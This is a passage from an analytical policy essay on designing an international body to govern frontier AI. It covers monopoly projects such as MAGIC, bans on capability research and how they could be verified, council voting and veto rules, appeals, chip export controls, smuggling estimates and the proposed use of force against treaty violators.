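If companies could continue their own frontier work, a joint laboratory would also add another competitor to the race. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose avoiding this by reserving one tier of systems for the laboratory. They keep the laboratory separate from the monitoring agency, which is wise because an agency that ran the laboratory would be inspecting its own staff.

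### An exclusive project

The most far-reaching proposals would give one project a monopoly on frontier AI. Hausenloy and colleagues propose MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a compute limit. In 2023 they suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable ones, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023), which makes the same proposal, adds that a global compute cap would let the project's researchers work without racing competitors.

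The best argument for a monopoly is that a project with no rivals can take another year if it finds a worrying result. A company with competitors has to weigh any delay against the chance that a rival will overtake it.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a different monopoly in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, chosen for their intelligence ties or their role in making chips. They would hire one or more existing companies to build it and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in return for a lead large enough to let the project slow down at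 critical moments. Unlike MAGIC, which would stop unless it could prove its models safe, this project would eventually build superintelligence.

The project's compute limit looks too high to secure a monopoly. Members could train models below 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval, and Anthropic trained some of the record-setting models of 2026 with less than a tenth of that.

### Could the other members restrain the United States?

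MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964. An American company managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The United States began with about 60% of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969, and the members renegotiated its rules soon afterwards. From 1973 the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, and the American company later lost its management role.

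This shows that a dominant country can share control of an important technology and later accept a smaller share. But a satellite network would not have let the United States overpower its partners if the talks had gone badly. MacAskill's draft treaty would let the permanent settlement wait until five years after the project builds AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the country with the most control over the AGI might have no need to bargain.

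To guard against this danger, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of all the founding countries switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. These are good ideas, but half the computing power would be in the United States, and nobody has tested such switches against a government that controls the data centre.

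The draft treaty's voting rules also have a gap that might let the United States make major decisions alone. The United States would own 52% of the project, the other founders 15% and countries in good standing 10%, with 23% for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries could vote. If companies bought all of that 23% and only the countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding countries to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

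The money would be spread thinly across many countries. Half of the 10% for countries in good standing would be divided equally and half by population. If the project made a hypothetical profit of $1 trillion a year and about 190 countries qualified, Kenya would receive around $600 million, or roughly $11 per person. Hausenloy and colleagues propose first sharing scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to give to one more country. These might be worth far more to Kenya than the money, although that depends on the project choosing to work on diseases that matter there.

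### Which design passes the tests?

| Design | Conflict of interest | Concentration of power | Expertise | Sharing of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator that builds nothing | Lowest | Lowest | Likely to fall behind | None, unless another body provides it |
| Regulator with safety research | Low, mainly over its own methods | Low | Good on testing, weaker on training | Shared safety tools |
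| Joint laboratory | High if the regulator runs it | Moderate | Very good | Shared research and access |
| Exclusive project | Highest if it also polices the ban | Highest | Best, but with few independent critics | Potentially the largest |

The knowledge argument of 1946 supports at least the second design. It does not require the body to own anything, because scientists can learn a great deal by testing and altering models that companies have built.

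For AI, a ban alone would make cheating obvious, which was the other argument for ownership. If nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, any run above that limit is a violation, whether or not an international laboratory exists. The laboratory would make violations harder to identify, because a government could claim that a suspicious data centre was working for the laboratory.

Monopoly projects also depend heavily on secrecy. Hausenloy and colleagues would isolate MAGIC from the internet, restrict what each scientist knows and stop staff from joining similar projects afterwards. They point out that the American military kept the nature of its wartime bomb project secret, even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Soviet intelligence knew about the project, however, and had sources inside Los Alamos. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that so much centralisation could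 slow safety research, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might work better.

An exclusive project makes most sense if frontier AI is too dangerous to leave to competing developers but too valuable to ban, and if several governments can restrain the most powerful government among them. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A regulator that does its own safety research looks like the best starting point, and governments could still set up a separate laboratory later.

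### Forbidding research

A body could direct research by choosing and funding projects, ban others from studying certain topics, or do both. Scher and colleagues rely mostly on bans. Their draft leaves chips and data centres in private ownership, though owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely.

They restrict research because a compute cap gets weaker as training methods improve. The draft covers four kinds of work:

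- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to train models across scattered sites or evade the compute limits
- better methods of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical staff would class each restricted activity as either controlled or prohibited. Scientists could carry out controlled activities under monitoring. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

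An earlier version, the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, was much broader. Its *Article VIII* covers any improvement in a frontier model's capabilities or in the efficiency of AI development or use, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The later draft restricts such work only if it would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification. *Article IX* of the earlier version would also allow the body to monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of certain researchers, while the later draft omits their whereabouts.

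### How would anyone know?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help enforce such a ban, though a few prevent violations rather than detect them. The measures range from rewards for whistleblowers to automatic review of a company's code.

The main problem is that a small team could make important discoveries through small experiments without breaking the hardware rules in MIRI's draft, which would let anyone keep 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Scher cites a study finding that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight such chips.

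Using the discovery is harder to hide. Many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large model, and some of the most valuable show their full benefit only at scale, so a secret team would eventually want thousands of chips. Most of those would be in monitored data centres, where inspectors could compare the training code with methods already known when the treaty took effect. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research, even if nobody had found the laboratory. This is probably the most promising of the 28 measures, although it would miss a government with its own large hidden data centre.

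The number of people to watch is also fairly small. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers. He also guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. A cut that large is plausible for companies, which need investors and premises, but much less so for a government that has decided to cheat.

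AI systems that do research themselves weaken this approach. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought it was not obvious that the AI models of August 2025 could speed up the path to superintelligence much. Claude has since begun to lead a good part of Anthropic's research, so a treaty that let people keep using current models would leave them with capable research assistants. Inspectors would have to check what people asked those models to do, as well as what scientists were doing. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but anyone with unmonitored chips and a copy of the model could avoid the monitoring.

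### Scientific freedom and vague rules

A ban on teaching and publishing would be a serious restriction on scientists, but there are precedents. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

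Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. MIRI's rule would be harder to follow than that one, because biologists know which microbe they are working with, while AI researchers may not know whether a new training method will "materially advance" superintelligence.

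Suppose a hospital laboratory finds a way to train a cancer-scanning model with a tenth of the usual compute. The method is legal as medical research but restricted if it also works for general-purpose models. The only sure way to find out is to try it on one, and that experiment might itself be prohibited. If the scientists could go to prison for guessing wrong, many would abandon useful work that the treaty was supposed to allow.

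The technical staff could answer questions about the boundary and change it as the science developed. This would help the hospital, but it would also let officials redefine an offence. Any change that made more research illegal should take effect only after it is published, and should never apply to earlier work. A list of methods that are always allowed would also help, because scientists could check it without asking anyone.

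Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. For example, a state could search a critic's laptop simply by claiming that the critic is an AI researcher. Scher suggests that searches might need approval from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. The best protection is to restrict as little as possible. If inspectors can reliably detect new methods when somebody tries to use them at scale, the case for banning lectures and papers is much weaker.

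A good reason not to bar the body from funding research altogether is that it could fund safety research for people whose jobs the treaty had ended. The International Science and Technology Center did something similar from 1994, when it began paying former Soviet weapons scientists to work on civilian projects so that they would not sell their skills.

### Writing the limit into the treaty

Suppose the drafters choose a regulator with its own safety research. The following clause is an illustration, and no existing proposal contains it.

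> The body shall not hold shares, debt or any right to income in a company that develops frontier models, makes AI chips or runs a data centre covered by this treaty. While they serve the body, staff shall not sit on the board of such a company, work for it or hold a financial interest in it, except through investment funds that track a whole market. They shall not work for it for two years afterwards. The body shall not train or sell AI models, except that it may alter a copy of a model, or train a small one, only to test safety or verify compliance. It shall keep these models in a secure facility and delete them when the work ends. The body shall not carry out, commission or fund research whose main foreseeable effect is to make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. It may carry out and fund research into safety, testing and verification. Before releasing any result,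 it shall have outside experts assess whether the result would break the research ban above.

The second paragraph has a precedent in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under that treaty, staff of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, may have no financial interest in that mining. The treaty also provided for the authority to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, which would have competed with the companies the authority licensed. A later agreement cut back the Enterprise's privileges. Without the exemption for market-wide funds, an ordinary pension could put an inspector in breach.

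**Testing tools** would be the easiest way around the clause. A good test contains hard tasks and an automatic way to score the answers, which developers also need for reinforcement learning. If the body gave companies its test of scientific ability, they could use it to train more capable models. The body could keep the tasks secret and release only the results, but companies would then find it harder to challenge a mistake.

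**Seconded staff** could carry knowledge both to and from their employers. An engineer on loan from a company might inspect a rival, learn its methods and return to the company a year later. The body should refuse loans from companies and apply the two-year wait to experts lent by governments. That would be expensive, since few people have the skills and the body would probably have to pay them during the wait.

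The body's funding could give it a financial interest in AI companies' success, much as owning shares would. If frontier developers paid the body a percentage of their revenue, its budget would grow with their sales and shrink whenever it paused a popular model. A fixed fee covering the cost of each inspection would avoid this. Accepting free chips from a company would create a similar dependence, so the body should pay the market price for its computing power.

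Like MIRI's ban, the fourth paragraph depends on the line between safety and capability research, which is blurred. A mistake in drawing that line would matter less here, because the rule binds one organisation instead of every scientist in the world. But the clause could not stop member governments from founding a joint laboratory under a separate treaty and putting the same officials in charge of it and the body. The body's inspectors would then examine a laboratory run by the people who set their budget.

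## Who would decide, and who would hold the body to account?

Suppose China suspects a company of hiding a prohibited training run in a data centre in Virginia and asks the body to inspect it, but the United States objects. The treaty's voting rules would determine whether inspectors reach the site, and existing proposals differ widely on those rules.

### A council of two

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the United States could veto the inspection because it is one of the council's first two members. Even if it agreed to the inspection, it could reject the inspectors, because the host and the requesting country must both approve the team.

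China would also get information from its own inspectors at declared training sites and from the technical staff, who would have to share everything they learned with both countries. The veto would therefore do the most damage at undeclared sites, which are the main reason for challenge inspections.

The United States and China would also control most other decisions. Together they would appoint the director-general, adopt the budget and amend the treaty. Either could overrule the technical staff, so if the staff paused an American training run, the United States could restart it. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any member's training run above 10^22 FLOP, so a Brazilian university might need permission from both countries. Brazil could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore it.

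Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect other powerful states to join the council later. This is a good argument for how to start. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the United States sees no need for global controls, and a government that sceptical is unlikely to join without a veto. But each new council member would also have a veto, so the council would find it harder to act as it became more representative.

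An AI treaty could keep vetoes over permission to train and abolish them for inspections, because blocking a training run prevents a possible danger, while blocking an inspection may hide one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that letting any major power block AI development could be desirable, because development would then need the consent of them all. It also describes chips that return to stricter rules when their current rules expire. A state that lost a vote could fall back on those stricter rules, which might make it more willing to give up its veto. According to the paper, however, major states are unlikely to accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

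### One vote each

An earlier version of the MIRI draft had a 15-member council, with permanent seats but no vetoes for the five permanent members of the Security Council. Eight votes would have been enough to order an inspection, so the United States would have needed the support of seven other members to block one at the Virginia site. The IAEA's 35-member board also decides most questions by simple majority.

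According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, the chemical weapons council generally needs a two-thirds majority on matters of substance, or 28 of its 41 members, so 14 can block an ordinary decision. A challenge inspection, however, goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council objects, and neither the country requesting it nor the country to be inspected may vote. The council usually seeks consensus, which probably gives a determined member more influence than its single vote suggests.

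Another option is to let all members decide. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the full conference tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a two-thirds majority. If all 193 members voted, 65 could block a decision and 129 could pass one. The 129 least populous members of the United Nations have only about 8% of the world's population. A day of debate among 193 governments would also warn the owner of the data centre. An assembly is better suited to approving budgets and treaty amendments.

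### Who gets a seat

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seventy years of argument over who sits on the IAEA's board. The outgoing board chooses the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, an arrangement that Iran has called "self-perpetuating". In 1956 India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, then a leading producer of nuclear raw material, replied that producers deserved seats because the agency could not exist without them. The Netherlands could now make the same argument for a seat on an AI body's board, based on its chip-making machines.

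IAEA members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the agency's board from 35 seats to 43. The change cannot take effect until two-thirds of all members accept it, according to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 had accepted. At two acceptances a year, the remaining 52 would take 26 years, even if no new members joined and raised the target.

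Some countries cannot stand for election because no regional group has admitted them. Mayhew recounts that Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join a group and was admitted only after nominating itself for a seat in 2025, against the Philippines. Twelve members still have no group.

An AI treaty should therefore assign every member to a region when it joins and fix a date for reallocating the seats. Otherwise, the countries that benefit from the first allocation will have little reason to change it. A fixed date matters more for AI than for nuclear energy, because the leading countries in AI may change within a few years.

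### Weighted votes and double majorities

Early international organisations usually required unanimity. *Lit review of some international organisations* describes how technical bodies began to use majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and how the International Monetary Fund and World Bank adopted weighted voting at the end of the Second World War. Developing countries opposed weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s.

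Under MacAskill's plan for an international AI project, published by Forethought, the United States could block an inspection on its own, because it would hold 52% of the votes and most decisions would need a simple majority.

Intelsat, the plan's model, gave the allies some protection. Forethought's history describes fourteen kinds of important decision that needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members could not agree within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block such a decision forever. A deadline like this would be useful in an AI treaty. But although Intelsat's rules stopped the United States from acting without its allies, they did not let the allies act against it.

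In MacAskill's summary, major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, require a double majority, which means a proposal must pass two counts, with two-thirds needed on each. If inspections counted as major decisions, the United States alone, or any four of the nine founders together, could still block one.

The rule would work better in reverse, with an inspection going ahead unless both a majority of members and members holding a majority of the weighted votes opposed it. The United States, with 52% of the weighted votes, could meet the second condition alone, but to block an inspection it would still have to persuade about half the other members.

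### Seats for companies and civil society

Bayer would give equal representation to states, industry, researchers and civil society. One precedent is the International Labour Organization, whose governing body has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers.

Suppose the AI body's council had 40 seats, ten for each of four groups, and decided by simple majority. The United States alone could not block an inspection. But if all ten company representatives opposed it, they would need only ten more votes to block it, and each company would have reason to oppose it for fear of being inspected next. Bayer recognises the danger of capture, in which a few interests gain control of an organisation, and proposes institutional checks, transparency and oversight by civil society. It would be safer to let companies advise on technical standards but not vote on inspections.

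| Voting rule | Who could block the inspection in Virginia? |
|---|---|
| Two members, unanimity (Scher and colleagues) | The United States alone |
| 15 members, simple majority | The United States and seven others |
| 41 members, two-thirds to approve | The United States and 13 others |
| 41 members, three-quarters to stop (OPCW) | 31 members, not including the United States |
| 193 members, two-thirds to approve | The United States and 64 others |
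| Weighted votes, with 52% for the United States | The United States alone |
| MacAskill's double majority | The United States alone, or any four founders |
| 40 mixed seats, simple majority | All ten company representatives and ten others |

### The director-general and the budget

A government that loses a vote can still put pressure on the staff. The IAEA's Statute bars staff from taking instructions from governments, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The agency's board appoints the director-general for four years, with the approval of the conference of all member states.

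Such promises did not protect José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW. In 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and pressed for his removal. Bustani said that Washington really objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal for international civil servants ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003 and awarded him damages, but by then he had a successor.

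Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could recall the director-general only if both agreed. That offers some protection, but each could refuse a second term, so a director-general who wanted one would have to avoid offending either country. A single seven-year term would remove that pressure. The treaty could also allow dismissal only after an independent tribunal had found serious misconduct.

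The draft makes council members pay for the regular budget. If the United States and China each paid half, either could cripple the body by withholding its share. The IAEA spreads the cost across all its members, following the principles of the UN's scale for dividing its budget, and a member that falls two years behind loses its vote. On the UN's scale, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%, so losing either contribution would hurt the body but need not close it. The treaty could also keep the previous year's budget in force until members agreed on a new one, so that no member could stop inspections by blocking a budget vote.

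### Where could a company appeal?

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts. In 2016, for example, an American appeals court ruled that the UN's immunity barred a lawsuit by Haitian victims of a cholera epidemic linked to UN peacekeepers. Immunity is useful because without it, a government could use its own courts to block an inspection.

A company wrongly told to stop training might have nowhere to appeal. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only member states can raise a dispute. The accused state has five days to explain itself, and the Executive Council can then rule. A Brazilian company, for example, would have to persuade its government to complain to the United States and China, whose own companies might benefit from the order. The IAEA's Statute sends unresolved disputes to the International Court of Justice, but only states can bring cases there.

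Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, faced a similar problem. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put him on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. He could not sue the UN, so he challenged the EU regulation that carried out the committee's decision.

In the *Kadi* judgment of September 2008, the European Court of Justice ruled that it could review EU law even when that law implemented a Security Council decision. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had violated his rights to defend himself, to judicial review and to property. The court left the freeze on his assets in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU gave him a summary of the reasons for listing him and kept him on its sanctions list.

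The judgment meant that European governments might have to choose between obeying the Security Council and obeying their own court. In December 2009 the Council created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. At first, the ombudsperson could only report to the sanctions committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, after eleven years.

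The ombudsperson has helped dozens of people, but the office is not a court. It covers only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, and it depends on governments to share secret evidence. The post was vacant for nearly a year in 2017 and 2018.

An AI company could try Kadi's route by suing the national regulator that enforced the body's order. This might work in Europe, but probably not in a country whose courts rarely rule against the government. Suing would also be far too slow, since a frontier model could be obsolete long before a seven-year case ended.

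### A faster remedy

The treaty should therefore create an appeals panel from the start. The panel could have ten days to rule on an order to stop training, which would remain in force until then. If the evidence was secret, a lawyer with security clearance could examine it on the company's behalf. The panel could cancel the order and award compensation.

For a run on 32,000 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip an hour, ten lost days would cost:

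*32,000 × 24 × 10 × $2 = about $15 million*

A body with a budget the size of the IAEA's could afford that occasionally. The company might lose far more if a rival released a model first, so the treaty would need to limit compensation.

Appeals are of little use if nobody knows why the body acted. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes rules for university committees that can veto research. The committee would publish a written record of each decision, covering the risks, the harm the decision should prevent and any conditions, with sensitive details protected. A treaty could require the same kind of record for an order to stop training. It should also require governments that vote against an inspection to publish their reasons, because refusing to act can be as much a sign of capture as acting unfairly.

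These safeguards could also leave the body unable to act. If an inspection needed five approvals, each with an independent 80% chance of success, it would go ahead only about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 33%). An inspection should therefore need only one approval beforehand, with a review afterwards. A long halt to training does more harm to the developer than an inspection does, so the appeals panel should rule before the council extends a halt.

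Reviewing decisions afterwards protects against capture only if the reviewers are independent of the governments and companies involved. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, which investigates complaints from people harmed by the bank's projects, is one model. Its members serve a single five-year term and may never work for the bank again. An AI treaty could copy both rules and bar former reviewers from working for frontier developers for several years.

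## What happens when a state breaks the rules or stays outside?

Even if the council votes for an inspection and an appeals panel upholds it, a government may refuse to let the inspectors in. A government that never joined the treaty has no duty to admit them. In either case, the other governments in the treaty have to decide how to respond.

| Response, from mildest to most severe | Legal basis | Who could block it |
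|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | The treaty's disputes article | Nobody |
| Finding of non-compliance | A vote of the body's council | Either the United States or China in the MIRI draft, or enough members under majority voting |
| Loss of votes, technical help or shared models | The treaty | The same council members |
| Sanctions by individual states | Each state's own laws | Nobody, though only large economies can do much harm |
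| Halt to chip sales | Export laws, or a treaty clause | The supplier countries, above all the United States |
| Binding UN sanctions | Chapter VII of the UN Charter | Any permanent member of the Security Council |
| Force | Security Council authorisation, or self-defence | Any permanent member can block authorisation, but nobody can veto a claim of self-defence |

### From a question to a penalty

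Most suspected breaches will be ambiguous at first, since unexplained chip-hours could come from a secret training run or from bad record-keeping. Baker and colleagues suggest steps that become more burdensome as the doubt persists. The body could ask for clarification, investigate one narrow point, demand more intrusive checks, ask the owner to pause a group of chips, and finally impose a partial penalty. A government can correct an honest mistake at any of the early steps without having been accused of cheating.

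Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours. It has five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council then finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the state to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. But the United States and China could veto any such finding against themselves. A simple remedy would be to bar the accused state from voting on its own case.

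Losing the treaty's benefits hurts only states that receive them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that a state that violates the NPT can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, it suggests revoking licences to use chips offline, or building chips that switch themselves off after a set amount of computing. Revoking licences would worry a country that rents or imports its computing power, but it would put less pressure on the United States, which would be supplying most of the benefits.

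Governments can also freeze assets, refuse visas and stop trade under their own laws, without the body's permission. International law lets a state injured by a breach suspend some of its obligations to the violator, if the response is proportionate and does not involve force.

Only the Security Council can order every country to take part in sanctions. The UN Charter requires a permanent member to abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China, the two countries most able to build frontier models, are both permanent members, so each could veto any sanctions against itself. The procedure that restored UN sanctions on Iran bypassed the veto, but the permanent members had agreed to it ten years earlier, and for a country that was not one of them.

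### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a penalty that needs no Security Council vote. His model is Article III of the NPT, which bars members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to countries without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members could sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be following its safeguards. A country that broke the rules would stop receiving these chips until it complied again.

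The agreement would need only a few active participants, because the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks a basic chip registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible, so every seller would have a reason to check the buyer. Later chips might need regular signed permission to keep working. Suppliers could then disable chips they had already delivered, as well as refuse to sell new ones.

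Chips also go out of date, so a country cannot stockpile them for long. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, after a two-year ban, a country's rivals would be buying about six times as much computing power each quarter as at the start. A stock of enriched uranium, by contrast, would still be just as useful for making a bomb.

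A ban on chip sales to a country might stop it from winning the AI race, but is less likely to stop it from causing a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's total. A country that already had 32,000 H100s could still complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 90 days, however many chips its rivals had.

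### How tight is the supply?

The supply chain still ran through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML in late 2026. Nvidia's strongest new competition is also American. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google, which together had the computing power of two million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. The body would have another company to watch, but no additional government would gain control over the supply.

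China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory shortage should ease by 2030, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind. The supplier countries therefore probably have several more years of leverage, though they may have less if a treaty takes until the 2030s.

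Smuggling is a more immediate weakness, and it is no longer safe to assume that it is minor. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found it relatively small and insignificant, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, enough for twenty training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

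Customs records also suggest that chips were smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not prove that every server missing from Malaysia's records contained them.

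On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said the company had complied with export controls. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, smuggled its chips. The US Justice Department is also investigating.

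These figures show what happened without an international registry or inspectors in the buying countries, so a treaty that provided both should do better. But a registry would not remove the main political weakness, which is that the United States controls much of the supply. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold machines or chips from American companies, but both depend on the United States for their security.

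China already faces restrictions, so a threat to impose them would have limited force. An offer to relax them might achieve more. Belfield similarly says that his agreement, unlike the 2024 export controls, would give China a way to regain access.

### Trade limits on countries that stay outside

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying outside the treaty. Its members banned imports of the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exports to non-members in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosols. A factory in a non-member country therefore lost its suppliers and customers in member countries. Every UN member eventually joined, although developing countries also received money under the treaty to change their equipment, and industry found affordable substitutes.

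An AI treaty could restrict trade in both directions. Members would refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members and refuse to buy AI services that ran on models trained outside the rules. The refusal to buy would matter most for a country that made its own chips but wanted foreign customers. It would do little against a government that wanted a model for its army or intelligence services, and such a government is unlikely to accept a substitute for frontier AI.

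The Montreal Protocol also let members keep trading with a non-member if the members agreed that it was following the rules. An AI treaty would need the same exception because of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but cannot join most treaties. Without it, a ban on trade with non-members would cut members off from their main chip supplier. Taiwan already accepts IAEA safeguards without being a member of the agency, so there is a precedent.

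Some countries will consider any such system unfair. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, to resent limits on their access. He compares this to the old complaint that the NPT divides the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not. The complaint would be harder to answer if the United States could approve its own training runs while deciding who else could buy chips, so the same safeguards would have to apply to the suppliers.

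### Force as a last resort

Article XII of the MIRI draft would let a member take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that somebody was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions could include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres, and the target could be a member, a non-member or a private group.

Except in an emergency, a member planning an attack would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards.

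Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that governments that understood this would use force to stop it whether or not a treaty said so. Similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. The drafters think stating it would deter cheating more effectively and let them limit the use of force. They especially want to deter a government that wrongly expects superintelligence to benefit it, because fear of the technology would not restrain such a government.

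The legal objection is that the UN Charter bans the use of force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. The draft relies on self-defence and says it may have to be pre-emptive. Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to happen, but training a model is not an armed attack, and any harm from it could be months or years away. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

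The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* makes a similar argument about the 2026 strikes on Iran, which was negotiating at the time and was not attacking the United States or Israel. Those strikes support MIRI's claim that governments will act on their fears regardless of the law, but they do not make such attacks lawful. Article XII could not make them lawful either, because the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, and a non-member would not have agreed to the treaty.

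Hacking is easier to justify. *Attacking Big Data*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that most cyber sabotage, including corrupting a model's training data, would probably not count as a use of force. Such sabotage could still break other rules of international law.

### The risk of war

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting banks and payments in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the attacks as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Chatham House's *The world’s internet infrastructure is under threat* (2026) reports that the region's main taxi and delivery service took 48 hours to recover fully. Legal analysts at Just Security concluded that Iran's bombardment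 of the two countries, which included the data centres, had started an armed conflict with both. An attack under Article XII could easily have the same effects, even if the attacker called it narrow and protective.

The danger would be far greater between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But they think either might take the risk if the rival seemed close to a decisive advantage, especially if its AI systems were visibly improving themselves.

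Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could itself keep the peace. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", each power would hold back from a race to superintelligence because it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tests the idea on an American project and gives rough personal estimates for three steps:

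- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone
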